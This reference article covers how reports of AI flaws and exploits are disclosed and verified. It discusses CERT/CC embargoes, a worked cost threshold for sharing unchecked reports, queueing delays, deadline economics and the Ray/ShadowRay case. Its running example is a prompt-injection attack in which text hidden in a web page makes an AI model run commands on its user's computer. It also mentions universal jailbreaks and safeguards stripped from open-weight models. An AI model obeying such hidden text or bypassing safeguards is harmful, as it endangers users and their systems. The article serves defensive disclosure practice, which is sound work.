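# Speed and verification in sharing reports of AI vulnerabilities and exploits

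## How a report about an AI flaw reaches the people who can act on it

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling people about a security weakness in a product so that someone can fix it or guard against it. The practice began with ordinary software. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of software weaknesses since 1988 and now does some of the same work for AI. The faults reported in AI systems are more varied than those in ordinary software. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a policy on the safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. This includes both bugs in the code around a model and jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A vulnerability is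 a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method or program for using it.

The person who finds a flaw can rarely fix it. The people who can reduce the harm, here called defenders, work for the developer, for companies that run the system, for network operators or for government agencies. Until they act, attackers who know of the flaw can use it, and the length of this exposure window depends partly on how fast the report reaches defenders. Checking the report along the way takes time, but it protects defenders from false positives, which are reports that turn out not to describe a real or usable flaw.

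### From finder to operator

A researcher might discover that text hidden in a web page can make an AI assistant run commands on its user's computer. The researcher would usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer privately and publishing once a fix exists or an agreed period has run out.

A report can be delayed before anyone reads it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that many AI researchers did not know which channels existed, and that developers often run two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. Jailbreaks are harder to report than software bugs. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).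 Both authors have dealt with developers over jailbreaks, and they write from the finder's perspective. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The email included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

A developer who doesn't respond can delay a report for weeks. Mindgard, a company that looks for security problems in AI systems, asks developers in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to acknowledge a report within 7 days. It makes at least three attempts to contact them over 30 days or more before it may turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. CERT/CC then normally waits 45 days from its own first attempt at contact before it publishes. Together, the two waits come to about 75 days. In *Establishing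 a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners suggest that developers answer within two to three business days.

A coordinator is one kind of intermediary, a body that receives a report and passes it on. It offers a second opinion and knows whom to contact. CERT/CC analyses the report, tries to verify it and decides whether to help; it turns down some valid reports because they are minor or because it lacks the time. If it accepts, it contacts the developer, helps to develop and test a patch where necessary, and warns downstream companies, which build the developer's product into their own. CISA's analysts first search existing records and old cases to see whether the flaw is new, according to Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability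 Disclosure handling* (2026). They then ask the developer to confirm the claim and, if necessary, have a laboratory assess the technical impact. These checks filter out bad reports, but the developer still has to do its own, so a report may be delayed twice while somebody reproduces the flaw.

The developer first triages the report, sorting it by plausibility, duplication and urgency. A report that passes may still sit in a queue because, as CERT/CC observes, development teams are unlikely to have time for every report when it arrives. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* describes a seasonal rise in reports a few months before the big security conferences, as speakers prepare to present their findings.

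An engineer must then reproduce the flaw. For the hidden-text attack, that requires the same assistant, the same version and a similar web page. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, which matters for local law. Most reporting systems ask for the model's name but collect the other details only as free text, if at all. Each missing detail can require another exchange of emails.

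Legal worries can delay both the sending of a report and the reply. Probing a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies, and protections for security researchers may not clearly extend to jailbreaks, so someone who finds a flaw may hesitate to report it. A report also creates a record that the company knew of a danger, which might later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this discourages some developers from answering. They are inferring a motive, though, and a developer with too few staff to answer reports would look much the same from outside. CISA and its partners advise developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements.

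The finder and the developer may also disagree about how serious the flaw is. AI developers usually grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often against rubrics they do not publish, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to give low grades to protect their reputations. A finder who hopes for a bounty has the opposite incentive.

CERT/CC typically shares a draft advisory with the developer and the finder one to two weeks before publishing it. Either CERT/CC or the developer assigns the flaw a number from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public list of known software vulnerabilities, so that scanners, advisories and patch notes can all identify it the same way. The CVE record appears after the advisory, followed by an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database.

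Security vendors, which sell scanners and monitoring tools, turn published records into detection rules. For AI flaws, those records contain little they can use. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 vulnerabilities on the public site of the AI Vulnerability Database, none dated later than 2023. The AI Incident Database is far larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026. But contributors reliably fill in only basic fields, such as a short description, the date, the company involved and the people harmed, and it would be hard to write a detection rule from these.

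The report reaches the operator, the company that runs the assistant, last. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* separates coordinated disclosure from vulnerability management, the work that operators do once a flaw is public. Installed copies can therefore remain just as exposed after everyone involved considers the disclosure finished. They can also become more exposed, because attackers can sometimes build exploits from public reports or from the patch itself, according to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

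### Three levels of verification

The people who handle a report mean quite different things by "verified", and a defender may wait for more verification than the next step requires.

The least demanding standard is coherence, which a triage analyst can judge by reading the report. A coherent report names a real product, describes an attack and gives enough detail for someone to try it. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* advises presuming that a report is credible and then looking for reasons to disqualify it, such as vagueness about the versions affected, pages of raw output from a testing tool, or a predicted catastrophe with no explanation of how it would come about. Poor grammar does not count, since many finders write in a second language. A coherent report is enough for a defender to take steps that require little effort and are easy to undo, such as preserving evidence, searching the logs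 for the pattern described and asking the finder for whatever is missing. A company running the assistant in the example could switch off its web browsing for a day.

Reproducing the flaw is a stronger check. CERT/CC allows a report to count as credible once the developer or a third-party analyst confirms the flaw. Once the flaw has been reproduced, the developer can write a fix and try variants of the attack, security vendors can build detection from a working example, and a coordinator can warn downstream companies with some confidence. Finding the root cause takes longer and may involve debugging and source-code analysis, which CERT/CC treats as deeper work than basic validation. A lasting repair may depend on finding the root cause, but a warning usually does not.

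Agreement on severity helps defenders decide how much disruption a response is worth, such as whether to patch tonight or next month, or take a service offline. CERT/CC asks its analysts to judge whether a vulnerability exists separately from the finder's claims about its impact, because a report can be right about the vulnerability but wrong about its impact. Disagreement over severity therefore need not delay a fix. If a flaw becomes public before a fix is ready, CERT/CC advises that even a bare acknowledgement that the developer is working on it helps operators adjust.

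### Embargoes and their limits

An embargo is an agreement among those who know of a flaw to keep it private until a set date. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes by default after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. It considers 45 days already tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter limit would help. It also rejects keeping flaws private indefinitely. In its experience, finders who see no responsible route to disclosure often feel they must publish to make the developer act.

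CERT/CC lists four reasons to release early:

- there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw;
- adversaries are known to have discovered it;
- the developer does not respond, acts in bad faith or denies that the flaw exists;
- all known users have already patched.

Publication of a report is delayed when the developer is making progress in good faith, when the impact is severe (especially in safety-critical systems or critical infrastructure), or when new facts emerge late, such as a dependency nobody had noticed.

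CERT/CC's timing advice gives severe impact as a reason to hold back, while its disclosure policy gives an especially serious threat as a likely reason to publish sooner. The two are compatible if the decision depends on who else knows about the flaw. There is a good case for staying silent about a severe flaw that nobody is exploiting and nobody can yet fix, but that case is weak once attackers have it. However, defenders often cannot tell whether attackers already do.

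An embargo binds only those who agreed to it, so someone else may find the same flaw and use or publish it at any time. According to CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, leaks become more likely as more parties join and as the embargo lengthens. But leaving parties out means some defenders will be unprepared. CERT/CC also points out that a company that repeatedly releases early will probably be excluded from the next case, so a company with a fix ready may delay it to wait for the slowest participant.

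CERT/CC's advice is "Don't tease", because a skilled person who knows that a feature has a flaw can often find it unaided. This is a reason to avoid even short, vague public warnings, but a much weaker reason to avoid privately warning people who can act on the information.

### How AI flaws differ

Much of this practice assumes software that behaves the same way each time. A language model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, so one failed attempt to reproduce a jailbreak is weak evidence against it. Suppose a technique works on average once in ten tries, and each try is independent. A tester will fail on the first try 90% of the time and on all of the first ten about 35% of the time. It takes 29 tries to bring the chance of failing every time below 5%. An attacker can keep trying. More attempts will not help the tester, however, if they are using the wrong model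 version or settings, or if the developer has changed its filters since the finder's test.

Where the fix has to go also matters. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can adjust the classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses, and the change reaches everyone without any work by operators. Anthropic can widen what it calls a safety margin this way, though doing so blocks more harmless requests. One common reason for a long embargo is that operators need time to patch, and that reason mostly disappears when such a fix works. Downloaded software still needs an update on each machine. The assistant in the example might need both a filter on the hosted model and a patch to the program that runs its commands. Models with open weights, which anyone can download, are even harder to fix. The developer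 cannot recall the copies, and users can alter them to get around the safeguards, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains.

People disagree about how easily developers can fix even a hosted model. Google has argued that addressing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines and that they do not suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right about different jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher rating for jailbreaks that have no near-term fix.

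One jailbreak may work on several developers' models. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who finds a problem in one model is not looking across all the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, so if the first developer to receive a report fixes its own model, other models may remain vulnerable.

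Severity also depends on what attackers can already do without the jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability from December 2021 in a widely used piece of logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have rated as serious under the company's draft scale. The same behaviour today rates zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A rating can therefore go out of date without any change in the model, and raters need to know about other companies' products. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that government agencies reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variants, test it on models across the industry and rate its severity. This would improve the ratings but delay them if everybody waited for the last test.

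A defender deciding how long to wait risks acting too late on a true report, while attackers use the flaw, or too early on a false one. Acting on a false report wastes engineers' time, may take a working service away from its users, and makes the next warning easier to ignore. At intake, CERT/CC prefers to risk acting on a false report, because it considers a little extra work on a bad report better than rejecting a good one. That reasoning is persuasive when a bad report takes up only an analyst's afternoon. But when the proposed response is to shut down a model that millions of people use, the decision depends much more on how likely the report is to be true and how much harm each day of waiting would do.

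## When to share a report before checking it: a worked calculation

A coordinator with an unchecked report can forward it immediately to the companies that run the system, or try to reproduce the flaw first. The calculation below compares the expected losses from each choice. It is an illustration made for this reference, not a published method.

Let p be the chance that the report is true, h the harm that each day of exposure does, T the number of days that verification takes, and c the cost of acting on a false report. Let L be the expected extra loss from leaks if a true report circulates early. Sharing a true report first saves T days of harm, worth hT, but adds L. Sharing a false one costs c. Sharing first is therefore better when

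p(hT − L) > (1 − p)c

If L is as large as hT, early sharing never pays. Otherwise it pays once p exceeds the threshold

p* = c / (c + hT − L)

Suppose that shutting down the assistant that obeys text hidden in web pages would cost the company $20,000 if the report were a false alarm, that a real flaw does $5,000 of harm a day, and that verification takes four days. With no risk of leaks, the threshold is 20/(20 + 20), or 0.5, so the coordinator should forward any report that is more likely true than not. The table shows the threshold for different values, with money in thousands of dollars.

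| What the recipient does | c | h | T (days) | L | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts the assistant down | 20 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Shuts it down while attacks are under way | 20 | 45 | 4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Only switches off web browsing | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Switches off browsing, which stops half the harm | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Shuts it down, with some risk of leaks | 20 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 0.67 |
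| Shuts it down, when a check takes four hours | 20 | 5 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.96 |

If a report has a 30% chance of being true, the coordinator should share it before checking it if the company will respond by switching off browsing, but should check it first if the company will shut everything down. So the coordinator has to know how recipients will respond to a warning. It can partly influence their response by saying that nobody has reproduced the flaw yet and recommending that they switch off only browsing. Some reporting laws use a similar approach, with a short early warning before the full report.

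Even a brief check can change the decision. Suppose one incoming report in five is true, and a ten-minute check for coherence passes 90% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones. A report that passes then has a 53% chance of being true, which is just enough to justify a shutdown. One that fails has a 3% chance, which is too low to justify even switching off browsing.

### The cost of leaks

L depends on how many people receive the warning and what it contains. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, and a leak would do $100,000 of extra damage. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is just under 10%, and the shutdown threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.66. With 100 recipients the chance is 63%. L is then far above the $20,000 that early sharing could save, and the coordinator should check first however credible the report looks.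 If attacks are already doing $45,000 of harm a day, though, the same 100 recipients raise the threshold only from 0.1 to 0.15. (A wider warning would normally prevent more harm as well, so a coordinator has to estimate the two together.)

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that full disclosure of vulnerabilities, compared with limited disclosure, made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and raised the risk of a first attack. This doesn't give a value of L for a private warning to ten companies, but it is a good reason to leave out any details an attacker would need.

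Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, publishes very little about a flaw at first. Under a trial policy that Willis (2025) announced, the team publishes, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the vendor's name, the product, the report date and the date the 90-day deadline expires. Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, joined the trial. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a report to Apple on October 30, 2026 about "macOS Frameworks", with a deadline of January 28, 2027. A label that broad gives attackers little to search for. They would learn much more from the same notice about a small library with one risky function, and CERT/CC's warning against teasing would fully apply.

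### Flaws that appear only sometimes

T also depends on how easily a tester can reproduce the flaw. If a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts, a tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If each attempt requires an AI agent to complete a half-hour task, 59 attempts in a row take almost 30 hours, though a tester with enough accounts can run them in parallel.

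The coordinator can use the results before the tester has finished. Suppose the report starts with a 50% chance of being true, and that a false report would never produce a success, so a single confirmed success would prove the report true. After 20 failures, the chance that it is true is still about 26%, which is too low for a shutdown in the example but well above the 9% needed to switch off browsing. After 59 failures, the chance drops below 5%, and neither step is worth taking.

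These figures rely on the finder's estimate of the success rate, which may be too high if the finder mostly remembers the successful attempts. If the jailbreak works on 1% of attempts, all 59 of a tester's attempts will fail more than half the time, and the tester would need 299 attempts for the same 95% chance of at least one success.

### Queues

A report can wait much longer for a check than the check itself takes. Suppose one person can check ten reports a day on average, reports arrive at random, and some take much longer to check than others. Under the standard queueing model, the mean time from arrival to finished check is 1/(10 − daily arrivals) days. That is half a day at 8 arrivals a day, 2 days at 9.5, and 10 days at 9.9, although the check itself still takes a tenth of a day on average. At 9.9 arrivals a day, the checker is busy 99% of the time and has almost no slack for working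 through a sudden cluster of reports.

This delay lowers the threshold for sharing, which in the shutdown example falls from 0.89 when a check takes half a day to 0.29 when it takes ten days. An overloaded desk therefore has more reason to pass reports on unchecked, but doing so leaves the checking to recipients who have queues of their own.

If more than ten reports arrive a day, the queue keeps growing. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models this problem for companies that receive reports of flaws found by AI tools. In the model, overload also makes triage worse, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. Triage quality is 1 as long as the load, which is arrivals divided by triage capacity, is no more than 1. Above that, quality falls to 1/(1 + γ(load − 1)), where γ sets how sensitive triage is to overload. If γ is 1 and 50% more reports arrive than the team can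 handle, quality falls to two-thirds, and the same backlog counts for 1.5 times as much exposure.

That equation is an assumption, and Faghani tested its consequences by simulation, not against company records. In one set of simulations, on networks of 260 systems with a few heavily connected hubs, AI sped up discovery eightfold. Doubling repair capacity left an index of compromise at an average of 0.66 over 32 trials, while weakening the links between systems by 60% left it at 0.83. The abstract suggests that weakening links can work better than faster repair in such networks, but in these simulations doubling repair capacity worked better.

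When a desk is near capacity, small changes in load make a large difference. In the example where one checker can handle ten reports a day and 9.9 arrive, adding a second checker would cut the mean time from ten days to about an eighth of a day. Discarding a fifth of the incoming reports at a glance would cut it to under half a day.

### Several intermediaries in a row

When several organisations check a report in turn, their mean delays add up. If a bounty platform, a coordination centre and a developer each take two days on average, the developer finishes on day six on average, after $30,000 of harm at $5,000 a day. If the platform instead sends everyone a copy on arrival, the developer can finish on day two on average. But the developer then also receives the false reports that the other two would have stopped. If these raise its load from 9.5 reports a day to 9.9, its mean delay rises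 to ten days, four days longer than the three checks take in turn.

Repeated checks also reject some true reports. Suppose 20 of 100 reports are true, and each desk passes 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. After one desk, 18 true and 16 false reports remain; after two, about 16 and 3; after three, about 15 and fewer than 1. The third desk spends two days removing two or three false reports and rejects one or two true ones. This assumes the desks make independent mistakes. If they all run the same test on the same wrong version of the model, the extra checks catch even fewer false reports.

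A fast lane moves urgent reports to the front of the queue without interrupting a check already under way. With 9.5 arrivals a day, a tenth of them urgent, urgent reports take about 0.2 days and the rest take 2.2 days, compared with 2 days without the lane. At 9.9 arrivals a day, urgent reports still take about 0.2 days, while the rest take 11. The average across all reports stays the same because the lane adds no capacity.

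Marking reports as urgent also stops working well once everybody does it. If finders mark 90% of reports as urgent, at 9.5 arrivals a day, those reports take about 0.75 days and the other 10% take 13 days. Somebody has to judge urgency before anyone has verified the report, and most finders want a quick answer. Evidence of actual attacks, which CERT/CC already accepts as a reason to publish early, would be a better test of urgency than the finder's own severity rating.

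### The economics of deadlines

The formula treats T and the harm that follows as fixed, but a developer's speed depends partly on what it expects to happen if it is slow. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public-minded coordinator that sets a protected period before disclosure and a vendor that decides when to release its patch. The vendor bears only part of its customers' losses, so it tends to patch later than would be best for society. A deadline makes the vendor bear more of the losses caused by delay. The best deadline in this model gives the vendor time to produce a patch but is short enough to make it hurry.

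Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2007), in *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge*, are less confident about deadlines. They compare immediate publication, disclosure to the vendor alone and mixed policies, and find that the best choice depends on the risk before and after disclosure, the users' costs and the vendor's incentives. In their model, a vendor may release a patch without a deadline, and a deadline does not always make it release one. They also find that warning selected users before a patch exists does not necessarily improve overall welfare. The threshold above counts the losses of everyone exposed, so a coordinator that counts only the benefit to the companies it warns will share too readily.

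*Network Security* (Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, 2010) models a vendor that chooses how much to invest in security and whether to disclose flaws. Releasing an update protects only the users who install it, and it helps attackers work out the flaw. Disclosure can therefore leave slow updaters worse off, which weakens the case for making it compulsory. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds attackers who must spend resources to search for new flaws. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only if enough users patch and searching takes few resources, because attackers would then strike even without disclosure.

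AI may be making that search easier. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that the usual 90-day deadline works under three conditions: attackers do not already know of the flaw, the developer can patch it before somebody else finds it, and attackers take longer to turn the patch into an exploit than users take to install it. AI agents make all three less likely to hold, since many people can run similar models on the same code, and some attackers now need only hours to build an exploit from a patch. In the threshold, independent discovery raises h and lowers L, because secrecy does not protect anyone from an attacker who already knows of the flaw.

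Landolt and colleagues look at the timing decision of the company that releases the AI model. In their game, a defender must find a flaw, then build, test and ship a patch and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or reverse-engineer the patch. If both sides get a stronger model on the same day, the attacker still has less to do. Releasing it to defenders first gives them a head start, and a private early report offers a similar one for as long as it stays private. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the success rates in the game came from a panel of language models. Real defenders also can't watch an attacker's progress, as the defender in the game can.

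Some evidence suggests that disclosure speeds up patching. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They found that, at any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once the flaw was public. They measured the effect of publication itself, and the threat of publication that comes with a deadline may have a different effect.

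Project Zero's record is more direct evidence about deadlines. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that vendors fixed 96.9% of its issues within the deadline, and that 60 vulnerabilities became public without a patch. Before the team existed, its researchers had tried other policies, including more than a decade of coordinated disclosure in which the vendor set the timing. The team says vendors did not respond to those policies as they did to deadlines. Average repair time fell from 80 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers credit greater transparency and responsible disclosure policies for improvements*. Only one bug in 2021 missed its deadline, though 14% needed a 14-day grace period.

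These numbers fit the theory but have no comparison group. Project Zero only suspects that disclosure policies caused the improvement, and vendors may have become better at patching for other reasons. The 90-day deadline was in force throughout those years, so it alone cannot explain a change between them. Schoen (2022) also counted only bugs that were reported from January 2019 to December 2021 and had already been fixed. A bug reported in December 2021 and still open when Schoen published in February 2022 would be missing, which makes the later average look shorter than it was.

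### False alarms and unknown numbers

The cost c in the formula covers a single false alarm, but earlier false alarms can also make recipients less likely to believe a warning. A coordinator that forwards reports right at the 0.09 threshold will send about ten false warnings for every true one. Evidence from tornado warnings suggests this can be dangerous. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms, other things being equal. The size of the effect may be different for security teams than for households deciding whether to shelter, but security teams also have limited time and have to decide which warnings to believe.

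The formula can include this cost. Suppose each false alarm makes recipients 5 percentage points less likely to act on the next serious warning, and that acting on it would prevent $180,000 of harm. The expected loss is $9,000, compared with the $2,000 cost of switching off browsing. Adding this loss to c raises the threshold for switching off browsing from 0.09 to about 0.35, but raises the threshold for a shutdown only from 0.5 to 0.59. Fatigue therefore matters most for warnings that seem to cost almost nothing to send. A coordinator can reduce fatigue by stating its confidence in each warning and promptly withdrawing false ones.

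The probability p is also hard to estimate. A desk can start with the share of similar past reports that turned out to be true, but that figure becomes unreliable when different people or tools start sending the reports. Harm is even harder to estimate, because it depends on whether attackers have the flaw and what they would do with it. It also probably changes from day to day. If few attackers know of a flaw on Monday and a working exploit spreads on Thursday, most of the harm comes at the end, so a one-day check on Monday adds much less harm than the daily average.

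If the coordinator knows only that p is between 0.2 and 0.6 and h is between $5,000 and $45,000 a day, the shutdown threshold could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and the formula isn't enough to decide whether to recommend a shutdown. If fatigue is negligible, switching off browsing is worthwhile for every p and h in these ranges. With the $9,000 fatigue cost included, it is worthwhile when h is near the top of its range, but not always when h is near the bottom. The best use of the first day may be to ask a few trusted companies to search their logs for the attack, since signs of real attacks would raise the estimates of both p and h before anyone had reproduced the flaw.

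## Flaws in AI software: Ray, Langflow and Microsoft 365 Copilot

The calculation above treats a report as either true or false. But with Ray, a free framework that spreads AI work across many computers, the people who found the problem and the developer agreed on what the software did and disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability. Attackers were exploiting it long before anyone settled the dispute. They attacked Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, within a day of an advisory. Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistant before customers knew the flaw existed.

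### Ray and its missing login

Ray runs jobs on a cluster, a group of computers that it manages as one. By default, two of its components did not check who was sending a job, so anyone who could reach them over a network could run commands on every machine. The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) found this on August 22, 2023, told Ray's developer, Anyscale, on August 28, and published its findings 91 days later, on November 27. According to Bishop Fox's timeline, Anyscale acknowledged the vulnerabilities on August 29. This seems to conflict with Anyscale's later position, unless the company was only confirming that it had received the report.

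Around the same time, the researcher Bryce Bearchell sent two reports about the same behaviour to huntr, a bounty platform run by Protect AI. Huntr closed both because Anyscale regarded the behaviour as intended. On November 16, Protect AI published other flaws in Ray, along with a ready-made exploit that relied on the missing login, although it did not list the missing login as a vulnerability. A working exploit was therefore public 12 days before the CVE Program's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) appeared on November 28.

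Bishop Fox says that a researcher reported a related Ray flaw to Protect AI on July 21, 2022, a year before the other reports. That date looks doubtful. If the year is right, the report stayed private for almost 16 months.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), dated November 30, says that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send it, so anyone who can send it a job already has the power an attacker would want. Anyscale therefore draws the security boundary outside the cluster and tells operators to block untrusted machines and the public internet from reaching it. The company decided against a built-in login because it feared operators would rely on the login too much and neglect to secure the network. It fixed the other four reported bugs.

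This is a reasonable design argument. Many administrative tools are dangerous to anyone who exposes them, and an operator who followed Ray's documentation was safe from strangers on the internet. Anyscale also conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a later release as an extra layer of security.

The argument for relying on the network alone depends on operators knowing where the boundary is, and many did not. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes widely copied deployment templates that made the dashboard listen on every network connection, and an official Ray guide that encouraged people to expose it. Industry experts who talked to Oligo had not heard of the job interface or the CVE. A later flaw, CVE-2025-62593, also weakened the argument. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability*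 (2026) explains that a malicious web page could use a victim's browser to reach a Ray installation inside a private network.

Each side could cite the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, 2026. Under these rules, organisations that assign CVE numbers should treat default settings that allow direct exploitation as vulnerabilities, but may make an exception for settings that are consistently well documented and widely known. Ray's default was documented, but Oligo's conversations suggest that it was not widely known. Assigners who cannot decide are to issue a number.

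### What the "disputed" label did

The CVE Program assigned the missing login a CVE number and tagged the record "disputed", which means that someone disagrees with the record. The programme does not rule on who is right, but several services that copy CVE records treated the tag as a dismissal.

OSV, Google's database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, was one of them. *Google's OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories* (Leitschuh, 2025) explains that OSV's conversion program marked disputed records as withdrawn. The program's designers wanted to avoid false positives and had also confused "disputed" with "rejected", the tag for records that the CVE Program has thrown out. Leitschuh raised the problem with OSV's maintainers on August 28, 2025, and a one-line change restored 500 to 600 advisories.

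Figures from runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) give a rough idea of whether that filter was sensible. Among records numbered for 2023, 2024 and 2025, 351 were still published with a disputed tag in January 2026, while the programme had rejected 117 others after a dispute. Hiding every disputed record would thus remove three surviving records for each one later rejected. The ratio varies by year (for 2024, the programme rejected 82 and left 105), and a surviving record isn't necessarily correct. Even so, hiding that many surviving records is hard to justify when a flaw can give strangers control of a server.

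Even scanners that did read the record could miss vulnerable installations, because many of them compare a program's installed version with a list of affected versions. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) lists only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the versions that Bishop Fox examined. Later releases accepted jobs in the same way, so upgrading to 2.8.1 could stop the scanner's warning without adding a login.

In February 2025 a separate CVE number appeared for Ray versions 2.9.3 to 2.40.0. GitLab's *CVE-2024-57000* (2025) records that GitLab withdrew its advisory within two days as a duplicate of the older number. The withdrawal was correct, but the older record still named only the two old versions. The broader GitHub advisory reproduced in OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023) now covers every release up to 2.49.2. It still omits later releases before 2.52.0, the first version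 with optional login tokens.

Companies that include Ray in their products had to decide what the dispute meant for their customers. Chainguard, which distributes ready-to-run software packages, gave different answers for two builds of vLLM, a program that serves language models. *CGA-6v3r-ch3m-465f* marks one build "not affected" and states that the vulnerable code is absent, but also repeats Anyscale's position. *CGA-49f8-3xr9-jgmp* marks the other "fix not planned" and notes that Ray provides no authentication. The builds may differ, but a customer who saw only the first notice would have no reason to check a firewall.

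The "disputed" tag did not even separate fixed flaws from unfixed ones. OSV's *CVE-2023-48023* (2023) still lists another Ray flaw as disputed, although Anyscale says it fixed the flaw in version 2.8.1.

The dispute also affected US government warnings. Many security teams use CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue to decide what to patch first. CISA adds a flaw only when affected organisations have a clear action to take. As of October 2025 the Ray flaw was not in the catalogue, which Leitschuh attributes to the lack of a patch. But blocking outside access to the dashboard seems to be a clear action, and both Anyscale and Bishop Fox had recommended it since 2023. VulnCheck, a company whose own catalogue has a looser entry rule, listed the flaw on August 24, 2024.

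The Ray report passed the second of the three levels of verification described earlier almost immediately, since anyone with a test cluster could reproduce the behaviour. More testing would not have ended the dispute. A statement that Ray runs commands for anyone who can reach it, with advice to close the port, would have been accurate whichever side was right.

### The ShadowRay attacks

Oligo named the flaw ShadowRay in March 2024, when it reported that attackers had taken over Ray clusters at companies and universities. Most of the clusters it identified already contained programs that mined cryptocurrency or gave an intruder remote control. Oligo also found passwords, keys to databases and cloud accounts, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some attackers could have altered or stolen AI models.

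Oligo valued the machines and computing power that might have been compromised at almost a billion dollars. The highest price it gave for renting one machine from Amazon was $858,480 a year. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. These figures are based on list prices for computing power and don't measure what victims lost.

When the attacks began matters more for disclosure, but the date is uncertain. The first mining program that Oligo noticed was installed on February 21, 2024, 85 days after the CVE record appeared. Oligo then found that the internet address involved had been accepting connections on the relevant port since September 5, 2023, and inferred that the breach might have begun then. An open port is weak evidence of a break-in. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public reference work on attackers' methods, also gives September 2023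 as the date first seen, but it cites Oligo and so is not independent evidence.

The evidence from Ray does not show whether attackers were already inside the clusters in September, a week after Bishop Fox's report to Anyscale, or started in February. Three months of private handling protected nobody on those clusters if the attackers were there in September. But if they started in February, they may have learned the method from the published reports, and withholding those reports for longer might have delayed the attacks.

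Estimates of how many servers were exposed differ even more. Oligo wrote of thousands, but on March 28, 2024 Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reported 315 exposed hosts. Censys searches the internet for visible services and could not tell which versions it had found.

Anyscale responded on March 27, four months after the CVE record, with a free program that operators could run that day to check whether a cluster's ports were open. *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) describes the program. The company acknowledged that a clean result could be wrong if a firewall redirected traffic from another port, and that a warning did not prove that Ray was the program listening.

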